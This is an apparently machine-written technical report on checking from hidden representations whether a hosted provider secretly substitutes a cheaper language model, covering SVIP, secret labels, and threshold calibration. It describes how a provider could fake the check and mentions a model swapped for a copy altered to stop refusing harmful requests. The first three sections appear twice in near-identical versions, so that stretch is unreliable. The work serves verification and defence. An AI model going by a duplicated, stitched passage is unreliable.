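# Checking from hidden representations whether a hosted language model is the one requested: thresholds, error rates and batch tests

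## What is the user trying to decide, and what can go wrong?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. Some developers publish the weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware run the model, but the larger open-weight models do not fit on an ordinary computer. For example, Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion weights and takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision. So most people send a prompt over the internet to a provider with enough hardware, name the model they want, pay that model's price, and get text back.

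Users of a hosted language model cannot see which model wrote the text. The rest of this report uses an example from *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026). A user requests and pays for Llama-3.1-70B (the specified model), but the provider runs Llama-2-7B (the substitute model), which is a tenth of the size, without telling the user. The user wants to know whether this is happening.

### Who is involved, and what each of them wants

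Sun and colleagues have a particular market in mind, with three parties. The user has prompts and no hardware. The provider, often a small company or an individual with spare graphics processors, rents out computing power. The platform brings the two together and takes a share; Akash Network, Vast.ai and Hyperbolic are among the real ones. (Two of the five authors of *SVIP* work at Hyperbolic Labs.)

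A provider can profit by substituting a smaller model, which needs far less memory and processing, while charging the same price. It can also reduce computation without swapping the whole model. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists rounding the weights to fewer bits (quantization), skipping layers, cutting off part of a long prompt, and reusing the stored answer to a similar earlier question. Substitution can also happen without any intention to cheat. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a provider under heavy load may reroute requests to whichever variant is available.

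Nobody knows exactly how often providers serve a different model from the one requested. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found 11 whose output did not fit the published weights. These 11 are not necessarily frauds. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers also change the output, through undocumented sampling settings or a default system prompt that the user never sees.

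The platform matters because a single user could not prepare a check alone. Preparing one requires running the specified model on many prompts to learn what its internal computations look like. Sun and colleagues give that job to the platform, which does it once for all its users. They argue that the platform has a commercial reason to do it well, since users who suspect cheating will leave. Ong and colleagues (2025), who propose a rival method in *TOPLOC*, correctly object that the scheme then depends on a trusted third party. The user of SVIP has to trust the platform instead of the provider. This helps when one platform lists hundreds of small, anonymous providers, but much less when the platform and the provider are the same company.

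The platform can prepare the check because the models' weights are open. It can download Llama-3.1-70B and run it on its own machines to get examples that certainly come from the specified model. It can do the same with Llama-2-7B to see what a swap would look like. With a closed model, only the developer could do this. SVIP requires only the platform to have the weights, and only while it sets up the check, so Song slightly overstates the requirement in saying that activation checks work when the verifier holds the weights.

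### Why the text gives weak evidence

Software first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces every token with a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises each token's vector using information from the tokens before it. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, while Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096. These vectors are the model's hidden representations. The ones of interest here are mostly the last layer's outputs, which the model uses to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

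The user usually receives only the tokens the model picks. Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so one token carries at most 17 bits of information, while the vector used to pick it contains 8,192 numbers. Two quite different models will also often pick the same token. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) says that a customer paying for a 70B model cannot tell it from a 7B model that happens to answer their questions.

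Sun and colleagues trained a text classifier with 90,000 prompts to tell the answers of Llama-2-13B from those of six smaller models, then tested it with 10,000 more. The classifier accepted 63.9% of the genuine texts and 58.9% of the others, so it barely distinguished them. I would not rest the case on one classifier, and the evidence elsewhere is mixed.

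## What is the user trying to decide, and what can go wrong?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. Some developers publish the weights, so in principle anyone can run the model, but the larger open-weight models do not fit on an ordinary computer. Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion weights and takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision. Most people therefore send their prompts over the internet to a provider with enough hardware, name the model they want, pay that model's price, and get text back.

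Users of a hosted language model cannot see which model wrote the text. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that we will use throughout. A user asks and pays for Llama-3.1-70B (the specified model), but the provider secretly runs Llama-2-7B (the substitute model), which is a tenth of the size. The user wants to know whether this is happening.

### Who is involved, and what each of them wants

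Sun and colleagues have a particular market in mind, with three parties. The user has prompts and no hardware. The provider, often a small company or an individual with spare graphics processors, rents out computing power. The platform brings the two together and profits from doing so; Akash Network, Vast.ai and Hyperbolic are real examples. (Two of the five authors of *SVIP* work at Hyperbolic Labs.)

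A provider can save money by serving a smaller model, which needs far less memory and processing, while charging the same price. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists less crude ways to save: rounding the weights to fewer bits (quantization), skipping layers, cutting off part of a long prompt, or reusing a stored answer to a similar earlier request. A provider may also substitute a model without intending to cheat, for example by rerouting requests to a less busy variant when under heavy load (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*).

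Nobody knows exactly how common this is. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models produced output that did not fit the published weights. These 11 are not necessarily frauds. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers also alter the output, through undocumented sampling settings or a default system prompt.

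The platform matters because a single user could hardly prepare a check alone. Preparing one means running the specified model on many prompts and learning what its internal computations look like. Sun and colleagues give this job to the platform, which does it once for all its users. They argue that the platform has a commercial reason to do it well, since users who suspect cheating will leave. Ong and colleagues (2025), who propose a rival method in *TOPLOC*, correctly object that the scheme then depends on a trusted third party, since the user of SVIP trusts the platform in place of the provider. That is a real gain where one platform lists many small, little-known providers, but much less of one where the platform and the provider are the same company.

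The platform can prepare the check because the models' weights are open. It can download Llama-3.1-70B and run it on hardware it trusts to get examples that it knows come from the specified model. It can do the same with Llama-2-7B to see what a swap would look like. With a closed model, only the developer and its partners could do this. Song says that checks of this kind, including SVIP, work when the verifier holds the weights. This slightly overstates what SVIP requires, because only the platform needs the weights, and only while it sets up the check.

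### Why the text gives weak evidence

Software first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces every token with a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every token's vector, mixing in information from the tokens before it. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, while Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096. These internal vectors are the model's hidden representations, and the ones of interest here are mostly the last layer's outputs. The model uses these outputs to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

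The user normally receives only the chosen tokens. Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so one token carries at most 17 bits, while the vector the model computes it from has 8,192 numbers. Two very different models will also often choose the same token. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) observes that a customer paying for a 70B model cannot tell it from a 7B model that happens to answer that customer's questions.

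Sun and colleagues used 90,000 prompts to train a text classifier to tell the answers of Llama-2-13B from those of six smaller models, then tested it on 10,000 more. It accepted 63.9% of the genuine texts and 58.9% of the others, so it barely distinguished them. Cai and colleagues mention earlier results of about 98% accuracy between different models and about 80% between larger and smaller members of one series, so a swap from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-2-7B is probably among the easier ones to spot. But when the substitute was a quantized copy of the specified model, their own classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

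Capability tests can also miss a substitution. In November 2026, Prime Intellect disclosed that an intruder had replaced a DeepSeek model on its service for 53 hours with a copy modified to stop refusing harmful requests. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* that the copy's scores on two capability benchmarks were unchanged. The provider was a victim and saved no money from the swap, but its customers still got a model they had not requested.

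### Why not run the model again, or demand a proof?

The obvious check is to run the specified model on the same prompt and compare the answers, but this requires hardware the user lacks. Even with the hardware, two runs of that model can give different answers, because rounding errors depend on the order of arithmetic operations, which changes with server load and equipment. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through Qwen-3-235B, with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different texts.

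A cryptographic proof would be much stronger evidence. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights. It then sends a proof with each answer that those weights produced the answer from the user's prompt. The user can check the proof without running the model.

Cryptographic proofs of inference have been slow to produce. Sun and colleagues compare their method, SVIP, with zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, which took 803 seconds to prove a single prompt on Llama-2-13B and 3.95 seconds to verify the proof. SVIP takes less than 0.01 seconds per prompt. (For the smaller Llama-2-7B, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds with zkLLM.) Karvonen and colleagues add 986 seconds for the commitment to the model's weights and repeat an extrapolation from *TOPLOC* that an answer of 2,000 tokens would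 need about 23 days of committing and 18 days of proving. This overestimates the time because it assumes a new commitment and a new proof for every token. A provider needs to commit to its weights only once, and one proof can cover a whole answer.

The 803-second figure is also out of date. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a 4,096-token sequence on Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. That model is more than twice as large as Llama-2-13B, and the proof was 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and per token. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, report 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a 400-billion-weight model. Song puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

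So proof is now possible but expensive. Solberg's proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, while computing the same tokens on the same hardware costs about an eighth of a cent. An auditor might pay that occasionally, but a provider competing on price will not pay it for every answer. A second problem will remain even with faster hardware. To avoid the rounding problem, these systems prove a version of the model that works in whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version. The user would therefore have excellent evidence about a model slightly different from the one advertised. In Solberg's case, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions.

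### One response and one provider

Checking hidden representations is an alternative that takes less computation. The provider returns the text along with data computed from the model's hidden representations, and the user (or someone acting for the user) scores that data. In SVIP, a small network trained only on the specified model turns the data into a prediction, which the user compares with a secret label. If the score is good enough, the response passes, meaning the check attributes it to the specified model. Otherwise it fails.

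Four things can happen to a single response. The percentages are those that Sun and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-2-7B as the substitute.

| What the provider ran | The response passes | The response fails |
|---|---|---|
| Specified model | True positive: p1 = 96.87% | False negative: 1 − p1 = 3.13% |
| Substitute model | False positive: p0 = 0.81% | True negative: 1 − p0 = 99.19% |

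Each percentage is a share of its row's total. The false negative rate is the chance that a response from the requested model fails the check, and the false positive rate is the chance that a response from a substitute passes.

But the user wants to judge the provider, and a single result is a poor guide to that even with error rates this low. Suppose the user sends 30 prompts and the errors are independent. An honest provider will fail at least once with a probability of about 61%, so a rule that rejects providers after one failure would reject most of the honest ones. A provider that runs Llama-2-7B every time will pass at least once with a probability of about 22%.

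The user therefore has to make a second decision, about the whole batch. Sun and colleagues compare the share of responses that passed with a batch threshold, τ. The null hypothesis is that the provider is honest, and the user keeps this assumption unless the results are strong enough evidence against it.

| What the provider is | Share of passes at least τ: declared honest | Share of passes below τ: declared dishonest |
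|---|---|---|
| Honest | Correct | Type-I error |
| Dishonest | Type-II error | Correct |

For now, we call a provider "honest" if it runs the specified model on every prompt and "dishonest" if it runs the substitute on every prompt, whatever the reason. By this definition, Prime Intellect was "dishonest" for 53 hours. A type-I error damages a blameless provider's reputation and may drive away its customers. After a type-II error, the user keeps paying for a model with 70 billion weights while getting one with 7 billion.

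The two tables correspond cell by cell. False negatives lower an honest provider's share of passes, which makes a type-I error more likely, and false positives raise a dishonest provider's share, which makes a type-II error more likely. But errors on individual responses don't necessarily make the verdict wrong. With 30 prompts and τ = 0.5, an honest provider is wrongly rejected only if 16 or more responses fail, and the expected number is about one. The error rates for a batch can therefore be far smaller than those for a single response, and quoting one as the other is a serious mistake.

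### Two opposite meanings of "positive"

The literature uses "positive" in two opposite senses. In *SVIP*, Sun and colleagues count an accepted response as a positive, as in the first table, so a false positive rate of 1% means that one substitute response in a hundred gets through. Cai and colleagues define a false positive as an honest provider that the test flags. *DiFR* likewise treats a flagged batch as a positive, so a 1% rate there means that the test flags one honest batch in a hundred. Comparing the *SVIP* and *DiFR* rates directly would confuse the risk to the user with the risk to the provider. *TOPLOC* reports no false positives and no false negatives in its experiments, which means the same under either definition.

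*SVIP* flags a provider that scores below its threshold, τ. Karvonen and colleagues also call their threshold τ, but they flag a batch that scores above it, because their score measures divergence from the specified model.

From here on, a positive is always a pass, and figures from papers that use the word the other way are converted to match. This differs from other areas of statistics, where a false positive is usually a type-I error. Here, a false positive on a response contributes to a type-II error on the provider.

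## How does a hidden representation become a pass or a fail?

SVIP reduces each response to one number, the distance between two short vectors. The user calculates one vector from data that the provider returns and the other from the prompt. If the two are close, the response passes.

Suppose the user asks Llama-3.1-70B "what country is the grand bahama island in?", a question from one of the datasets that Sun and colleagues used. The check has five steps:

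1. The provider runs Llama-3.1-70B on the prompt. The last layer produces 8,192 numbers for every token. At 48 tokens, the fixed input length in the experiments, that makes 393,216 numbers, or about 786 kilobytes at 16-bit precision.
2. The provider feeds these numbers into a small network supplied by the platform, the feature extractor g. Its output, z, is a vector of 1,024 numbers and takes up about 4 kilobytes. The provider sends z to the user along with the answer.
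3. The user runs a second small network, the predictor f, which turns z into a prediction of 128 numbers.
4. The user runs a third network on the text of the prompt. This labeling network also produces 128 numbers, which are the label, y. The prediction should match it.
5. The user measures the distance between prediction and label, and the response passes if the distance is below the threshold η.

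The verification function V is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

V = 1 if ‖f(z) − y‖ < η, otherwise V = 0

The double bars mean the Euclidean distance between the two vectors, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The platform chooses η from the distances it gets when it runs the specified model itself.

### Why other models should fail

Sun and colleagues call predicting the label a proxy task. The user can already compute the label from the prompt, so predicting it is useful only because the prediction should be right with one model's representations and wrong with any other's.

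To train the networks, the platform runs the specified model once on 150,000 prompts and stores the last-layer vectors (about 118 gigabytes for Llama-3.1-70B, at 48 tokens per prompt and 16-bit precision). It then adjusts the extractor and the predictor together until the predictions come close to the labels. Leaving the secret aside for now, the platform looks for the f and g that minimize

the average over prompts x of ℓ( f(g(h(x))), y(x) )

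Here h(x) is the specified model's last-layer representation of the prompt, and ℓ measures the error between prediction and label. The formula uses no other model's representations.

That omission allows the task to identify the model. Separately trained models may represent the same sentence equally well, but they arrange the information differently. The 500th number in a Llama-3.1-70B vector has no particular relation to the 500th number in a Llama-2-7B vector. The extractor learns where Llama-3.1-70B's vectors hold the information that the label depends on. Llama-2-7B's vectors hold it elsewhere, so the extractor's prediction from them is usually far from the label.

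*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* gives a more general reason to expect differences. If two models produce clearly different outputs, their internal activations must differ in at least one layer. In that paper's experiments, the differences typically appeared only in the late layers, which helps a check on the last layer. Experiments are still needed to show whether a particular extractor responds to these differences.

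When the platform trains on only the specified model, it doesn't have to guess which substitute a provider might use. But the training objective doesn't penalize good predictions from the wrong model, so training the specified model to pass doesn't ensure that other models fail.

Sun and colleagues tested this hope on six smaller models, and few of the models' responses passed. But all six have shorter vectors than the models they stood in for. Llama-2-7B's vectors have 4,096 numbers, for example, while the extractor for Llama-3.1-70B needs 8,192. The researchers lengthened the shorter vectors by multiplying them by a matrix of random numbers, which scrambles their arrangement further. So these results are little evidence of how a substitute whose vectors already have the right length would do. A quantized copy of Llama-3.1-70B would be the hardest substitute to detect, since its representations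 should be very close to the original's.

Sun and colleagues reject a simpler design, a classifier that predicts whether the returned vectors came from Llama-3.1-70B, because it would accept any genuine representation, including one stored from an unrelated prompt. In SVIP the label depends on the prompt. A vector stored from a question about car insurance would lead to a prediction about car insurance, which the user would compare with a label about the Bahamas.

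### Why the label needs a secret

The design so far has a serious flaw. The provider also has the prompt, so if the labeling rule is public, the provider can compute the label and fit a vector to it without running any language model.

Sun and colleagues tested this with a very simple public label that lists which common words appear in the prompt. (With a vocabulary of a, b, c and d, the text "abcc" has the label 1, 1, 1, 0.) Vectors fitted to this label passed the check for 99.9% of 10,000 test prompts. A public label therefore gives almost no protection against a provider that knows how the check works.

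In SVIP, the platform gives the user, but not the provider, a 48-bit secret, s. The labeling network takes both the prompt, x, and the secret as input, so the label becomes y(x, s). The provider can still read the prompt, but it no longer knows the label that the prediction should match.

If the label changes with the secret, an honest provider's vector has to change with it, because the predictor could not otherwise produce the right label. The platform therefore runs the secret through another small network, t, and sends the provider the result, t(s), a vector of the same length as one token's representation. The provider places it in front of the prompt's vectors, as if it were one more token, and runs the extractor on the whole sequence. The network t stays with the platform.

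The full training objective is to find the f, g and t that minimize

the average over prompts x and secrets s of ℓ( f(g(t(s) ⊕ h(x))), y(x, s) )

where ⊕ means placing one in front of the other. The platform pairs each of the 150,000 training prompts with four secrets, which gives 600,000 examples. The verification function stays the same, except that the label is now y(x, s).

| | Holds | Does not hold |
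|---|---|---|
| User | Secret s, predictor f, labeling network y, threshold η | Specified model, network t |
| Provider | Specified model, extractor g, transformed secret t(s) | Secret s |
| Platform | All of the above | |

The platform trains the labeling network beforehand, on 100,000 prompts with eight secrets each. The training aims to push the labels for the same prompt under different secrets as far apart as possible. It also aims to separate the labels for different prompts according to how much the prompts differ in meaning, as measured by an existing sentence-embedding model (a network that turns a sentence into a vector).

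The check would not work without the second aim. If the network gave every prompt the same label under a given secret, the labels would still vary with the secret, so the first aim would be satisfied. But the extractor could then predict the label from t(s) alone, and it would be right whichever model had read the prompt.

A provider that guesses the secret can pass with any secret whose label is within η of the right label, so its chance is much higher than the chance of guessing all 48 bits, which is about one in 281 trillion. Sun and colleagues found that two random secrets gave labels at least η apart 99.87% of the time for Llama-3.1-70B, so a single guess would succeed about once in 770 tries. This is still good enough, because a provider that simply runs Llama-2-7B and returns its output passes more often, 0.81% of the time.

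### Why the secret has to change

A fixed secret gets weaker with use because every honest response gives the provider another example of a correct vector under that secret. With enough examples, the provider could learn to imitate these vectors using a cheaper model. The platform therefore activates a new secret after a set number of prompts, typically 400 to 600. Examples collected under the old secret are of little use under the new one.

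Sun and colleagues chose these numbers by experiment. They trained imitations on growing numbers of prompts and noted when half of them passed. For Llama-2-13B, fewer than half passed with up to 400 prompts under one secret. For Llama-3.1-70B, that limit was 600 to 800 prompts, depending on the substitute.

A 50% pass rate is a lenient threshold for deciding that the check has failed. The experiment would count the check as still holding against a provider whose imitations pass 40% of the time, even though a provider that doesn't try to imitate anything passes only 0.81% of the time. A cautious platform could change the secret much earlier, and has little reason not to apart from the second limit.

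A provider can sign up as a user and see both a secret and its transformed version. With enough of these pairs, it might work out how one relates to the other. To slow this down, the platform restricts how often a new secret can be activated and retrains the networks after using 200,000 secrets. In tests, nobody could recover a secret from up to 10,000 pairs. With 200,000 pairs, the recovery rate was between 12% and 40%, depending on the specified model. To get that many pairs, a provider would have to obtain every secret issued since the last retraining.

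Multiplying the two limits gives the capacity that Sun and colleagues report, 80 to 120 million prompts between retrainings. This assumes that every secret is used to its limit. If each user received a new secret and sent only 30 prompts, 200,000 secrets would cover 6 million prompts. A platform with many occasional users would therefore have to retrain after far fewer prompts.

### What the check costs

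For Llama-3.1-70B, Sun and colleagues measured these costs on one Nvidia L40S, a graphics processor for servers:

| | Provider | User |
|---|---|---|
| What it runs | Extractor (a 4-layer transformer) | Predictor and labeling network |
| Time per prompt | 0.0019 seconds | 0.0057 seconds |
| Graphics memory | 980 MB | 1,428 MB |

The two times add up to less than 0.01 seconds per prompt. They barely change with the size of the specified model, and for Llama-2-13B they are 0.0017 and 0.0056 seconds. The user's time would be longer on an ordinary laptop, but the networks are small enough to run on one.

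For comparison, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that published cryptographic proof systems need about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. At those rates, a 48-token input would take about 1 to 43 seconds.

Retraining the extractor, the predictor and the network t for Llama-3.1-70B took 5,125 seconds (about 85 minutes) on the same processor, and slightly less for the other four specified models. That time can't include running Llama-3.1-70B itself at 16-bit precision, because the model needs 140 gigabytes of memory and an L40S has 48. The platform needs larger hardware for that step, but it can store the representations and reuse them.

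The platform has to repeat this training for every model it wants to check, since only the labeling network works for all of them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* criticizes SVIP for this and for the constant refreshing of secrets. The refreshing is the stronger objection, because the protection lapses if the platform does it late or carelessly. The training is a minor burden, since it takes an hour and a half of computing per model.

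### What a pass covers

The label and everything the provider sends for the check come from the prompt. The calculation doesn't use the answer the user is paying for.

A language model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a stage called prefill, and then produces the answer one token at a time, a stage called decoding. SVIP checks only representations from prefill. The vector for the last prompt token determines the probabilities for the first token of the answer, but every later token depends on decoding computations, which SVIP does not check.

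So a pass is evidence that Llama-3.1-70B read the question about Grand Bahama, but not that it wrote the answer. When a provider simply loads the wrong model, by accident or to save money, the same model usually does both, and the error rates in the earlier table assume this. But Karvonen and colleagues note that prefill (reading the prompt) often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as decoding (writing the answer), so for most long answers SVIP doesn't check the step that takes more computing time.

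Sun and colleagues also tested only short text. They split each prompt into sentences and cut or padded every sentence to 48 tokens, roughly 35 English words. Many real prompts contain whole documents. A model computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, so the first 48 vectors contain no information about how the provider handled the rest of a long prompt, including whether it cut off the end, one of the savings that Song lists. The platform would have to train and test the extractor on longer inputs.

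The same dependence on earlier tokens could make honest providers fail the check. If a provider puts a default system prompt before the user's text, all the vectors after it change, and the extractor may no longer produce the right prediction. To avoid this, the platform and its providers would have to agree on the exact input the model receives.

Extending SVIP to the answer looks feasible, since the user has the answer and could compute a label from it. Methods that rerun the model already cover both the prompt and the answer. Karvonen and colleagues feed the two through the specified model as one sequence, and *VeriLLM* (2025) likewise reconstructs the hidden states for every position in a single pass.

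Even this would not show that the specified model wrote the answer, because a model can read text that another model wrote, and its representations of that text will be genuine. A check also has to establish that the specified model's probabilities and the sampling rule would have led to those tokens. Song's FlashProve-Next checks a random sample of the generated tokens against the sampling rule as well as checking the model's internal computations.

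## Where should the threshold for one response be set?

The distance d between prediction and label varies from prompt to prompt, even if the provider always runs the same model. Llama-3.1-70B mostly produces small distances and Llama-2-7B mostly large ones. In practice the two ranges overlap, so no threshold η avoids all errors.

Raising η lets more responses pass, whichever model the provider ran. Fewer honest responses then fail, but more responses from the substitute get through. These invented figures show the trade-off:

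| Distance threshold, η | True positive rate, p1 | False negative rate, 1 − p1 | False positive rate, p0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70% | 30% | 0.5% |
| 1.2 | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| 1.4 | 95% | 5% | 8% |
| 1.6 | 98% | 2% | 20% |
| 1.8 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 40% |

Plotting p1 (vertical) against p0 (horizontal) for every possible η gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where η is zero and nothing passes, and ends at the top right, where η is so large that everything passes. In the invented example, p1 climbs steeply to 90% by the time p0 reaches 2%, and then the curve flattens. If a check could not distinguish the models, p1 and p0 would always be equal and the curve would be a straight diagonal line.

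Changing η only moves the platform along this curve. If the error rates are too high at every point on it, the platform needs a better extractor. Each substitute also has its own curve, because p0 depends on which substitute the provider runs. For a given η, p1 is the same for every substitute, since it depends only on the specified model.

### SVIP's percentile rule

Sun and colleagues set η at the 95th percentile of the specified model's distances, the value that 95% of them fall below. The platform finds this value by running Llama-3.1-70B on a validation set of prompts kept out of the training. About 5% of honest responses should fail at this threshold. In the invented table, the rule gives η = 1.4.

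Other recent work on substitution sets thresholds in the same way. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) uses the 5% quantile of scores from honest responses as a baseline. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also takes its threshold from held-out honest data, although a binomial formula for the score was available. (In both papers a high score suggests the right model, so the threshold cuts off the lowest scores.)

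Like SVIP's training, the percentile rule uses no data from any substitute. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar problem in statistics, where detectors for fraud or equipment failure learn only from normal examples. It sets the threshold using additional normal examples.

However, the rule controls only the false negative rate. The false positive rate depends on how far the substitute's distances overlap with the specified model's, so the platform has to measure it separately. In SVIP's main test, the rule gave a false positive rate of 0.00% for every substitute for GPT-NeoX-20B and 2.44% when Vicuna-7B replaced Llama-2-13B. If a substitute produced the same distances as the specified model, 95% of its responses would pass.

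If the rate at which tested substitutes pass is 0.00%, the platform could raise η so that fewer honest responses fail, and might still reject every tested substitute. But a higher η would reduce the safety margin against untested substitutes, such as a quantized copy, and make the secret easier to guess.

The measured false negative rates for the five specified models ranged from 3.02% to 4.41%, all below the 5% target. For Llama-3.1-70B the rate was 3.13%, so η was in effect close to the 97th percentile of the test distances. Some deviation is normal when a platform estimates a percentile from a sample, but one would expect some rates above 5% as well. Sun and colleagues do not give the size of the validation set or explain the difference. The difference favors honest providers and means that the reported false positive rates are slightly higher than an exact 5% rule would have given.

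### Correcting for a limited number of distances

The 95th percentile of a sample is only an estimate of the true 95th percentile. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for turning scores into decisions with known error rates, provides a small correction that works for any sample size. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the standard version. Applied to SVIP, it has three steps:

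1. Collect n distances from the specified model, using prompts that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Choose α, the highest acceptable false negative rate, and calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
3. Sort the distances and set η equal to the k-th smallest. A new response passes if its distance is at most η.

With n = 1,000 and α = 5%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 950.95, so η is the 951st smallest distance. (SVIP requires a distance strictly below η, but this makes no practical difference unless distances are exactly tied.)

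The guarantee is that an honest response fails with a probability of at most α. It requires the n calibration distances and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the n + 1 values is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. The proof is short:

- Suppose there are no ties. By exchangeability, the new distance is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest of the n + 1 distances.
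- It passes exactly when it is among the k smallest, which has a probability of k/(n + 1).
- Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), this probability is at least 1 − α. The false negative rate is therefore at most α.

Ties can only help an honest response to pass. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the extractor. Even a useless extractor would satisfy the guarantee, but nearly all of the substitute's responses would also pass.

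The correction barely matters for large samples. With 1,000 distances, using the 950th smallest instead of the 951st would raise the expected false negative rate from 4.995% to 5.095%. But with 20 distances, the uncorrected rule uses the 19th smallest, and an honest response fails with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The corrected rule uses the 20th, which reduces this to 4.8%. With fewer than 19 distances, k is larger than n, so no observed distance is large enough to guarantee a false negative rate of at most 5%.

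### How far off one calibration set can be

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the platform could have drawn. But the platform draws one set, fixes η, and uses it for every response. If that set contains unusually small distances, η will be too low and honest providers will fail more than 5% of the time until the platform recalibrates. Sending more prompts does not help, because every response is compared with the same η.

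Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how large this effect can be. To see where the answer comes from, replace every distance by its true percentile, as a number between 0 and 1. If the distances have a continuous distribution, these percentiles are spread evenly over that range. The true pass rate at η is then the k-th smallest of n evenly distributed random numbers, which follows a known distribution:

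p1 ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

A Beta distribution describes a random quantity between 0 and 1. Its mean here is k/(n + 1), the same probability as in the proof. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) derives the same result from ranks alone, so the result holds for any distribution of the distances.

For n = 1,000 and α = 5%, p1 follows Beta(951, 50). The false negative rate has a mean of 4.995% and a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. The spread shrinks with the square root of the sample size:

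| Calibration distances, n | Standard deviation of the false negative rate | Range containing 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 points | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.69 points | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.22 points | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes. SVIP's platform could easily collect 10,000, since it already runs the specified model on 150,000 prompts for training.

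The formula also works on real data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) divided about 530,000 photographs of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. They used each set to choose a threshold with a target error rate of 10%, then measured the actual error rate on the remaining photographs. The 53 rates closely followed the predicted Beta distribution.

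These results also help to explain SVIP's low false negative rates. If the validation set had contained 1,000 independent distances, a rate of 3.13% would be 2.7 standard deviations below the expected 5%. That would be unusual for one model, and all five models had rates below 5%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation unless the validation set was much smaller, although the five results may not be independent if the models shared validation prompts.

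A platform may want assurance about its own calibration set as well as a good average error rate. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the distribution's lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives too high an error rate. With 1,000 distances, the true false negative rate exceeds 5% for about 48% of calibration sets. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, found the same problem when they simulated 1,000 data sets and set a threshold on each so that the observed error was at most 5%. The true error was below 5% in only about half of them.

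Their remedy is to choose a larger k. The platform picks a second number, δ, the acceptable chance of an unlucky calibration set, and uses the smallest k that satisfies

P(Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ

The left side is the chance that at least k of the n distances lie below the true 95th percentile (for α = 5%), which would make η too low. With n = 1,000 and both α and δ at 5%, the platform has to use the 962nd smallest distance instead of the 951st. This lowers the average false negative rate to 3.9% and keeps the rate at or below 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets, but slightly raises the false positive rate. The rule needs at least 59 distances, compared with 19 for the average guarantee.

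I think the stricter rule is better for a platform that judges many providers with one η, because an unlucky calibration would affect all of them. With 10,000 distances, the two rules give nearly the same threshold anyway.

### When the 5% does not apply

Exchangeability is hard to meet in practice because the calibration distances have to come from the same kinds of prompts, input format and software as the responses the user will check. On prompts unlike those used for calibration, responses from the requested model can fail the check much more than 5% of the time. Different hardware can also shift the distances.

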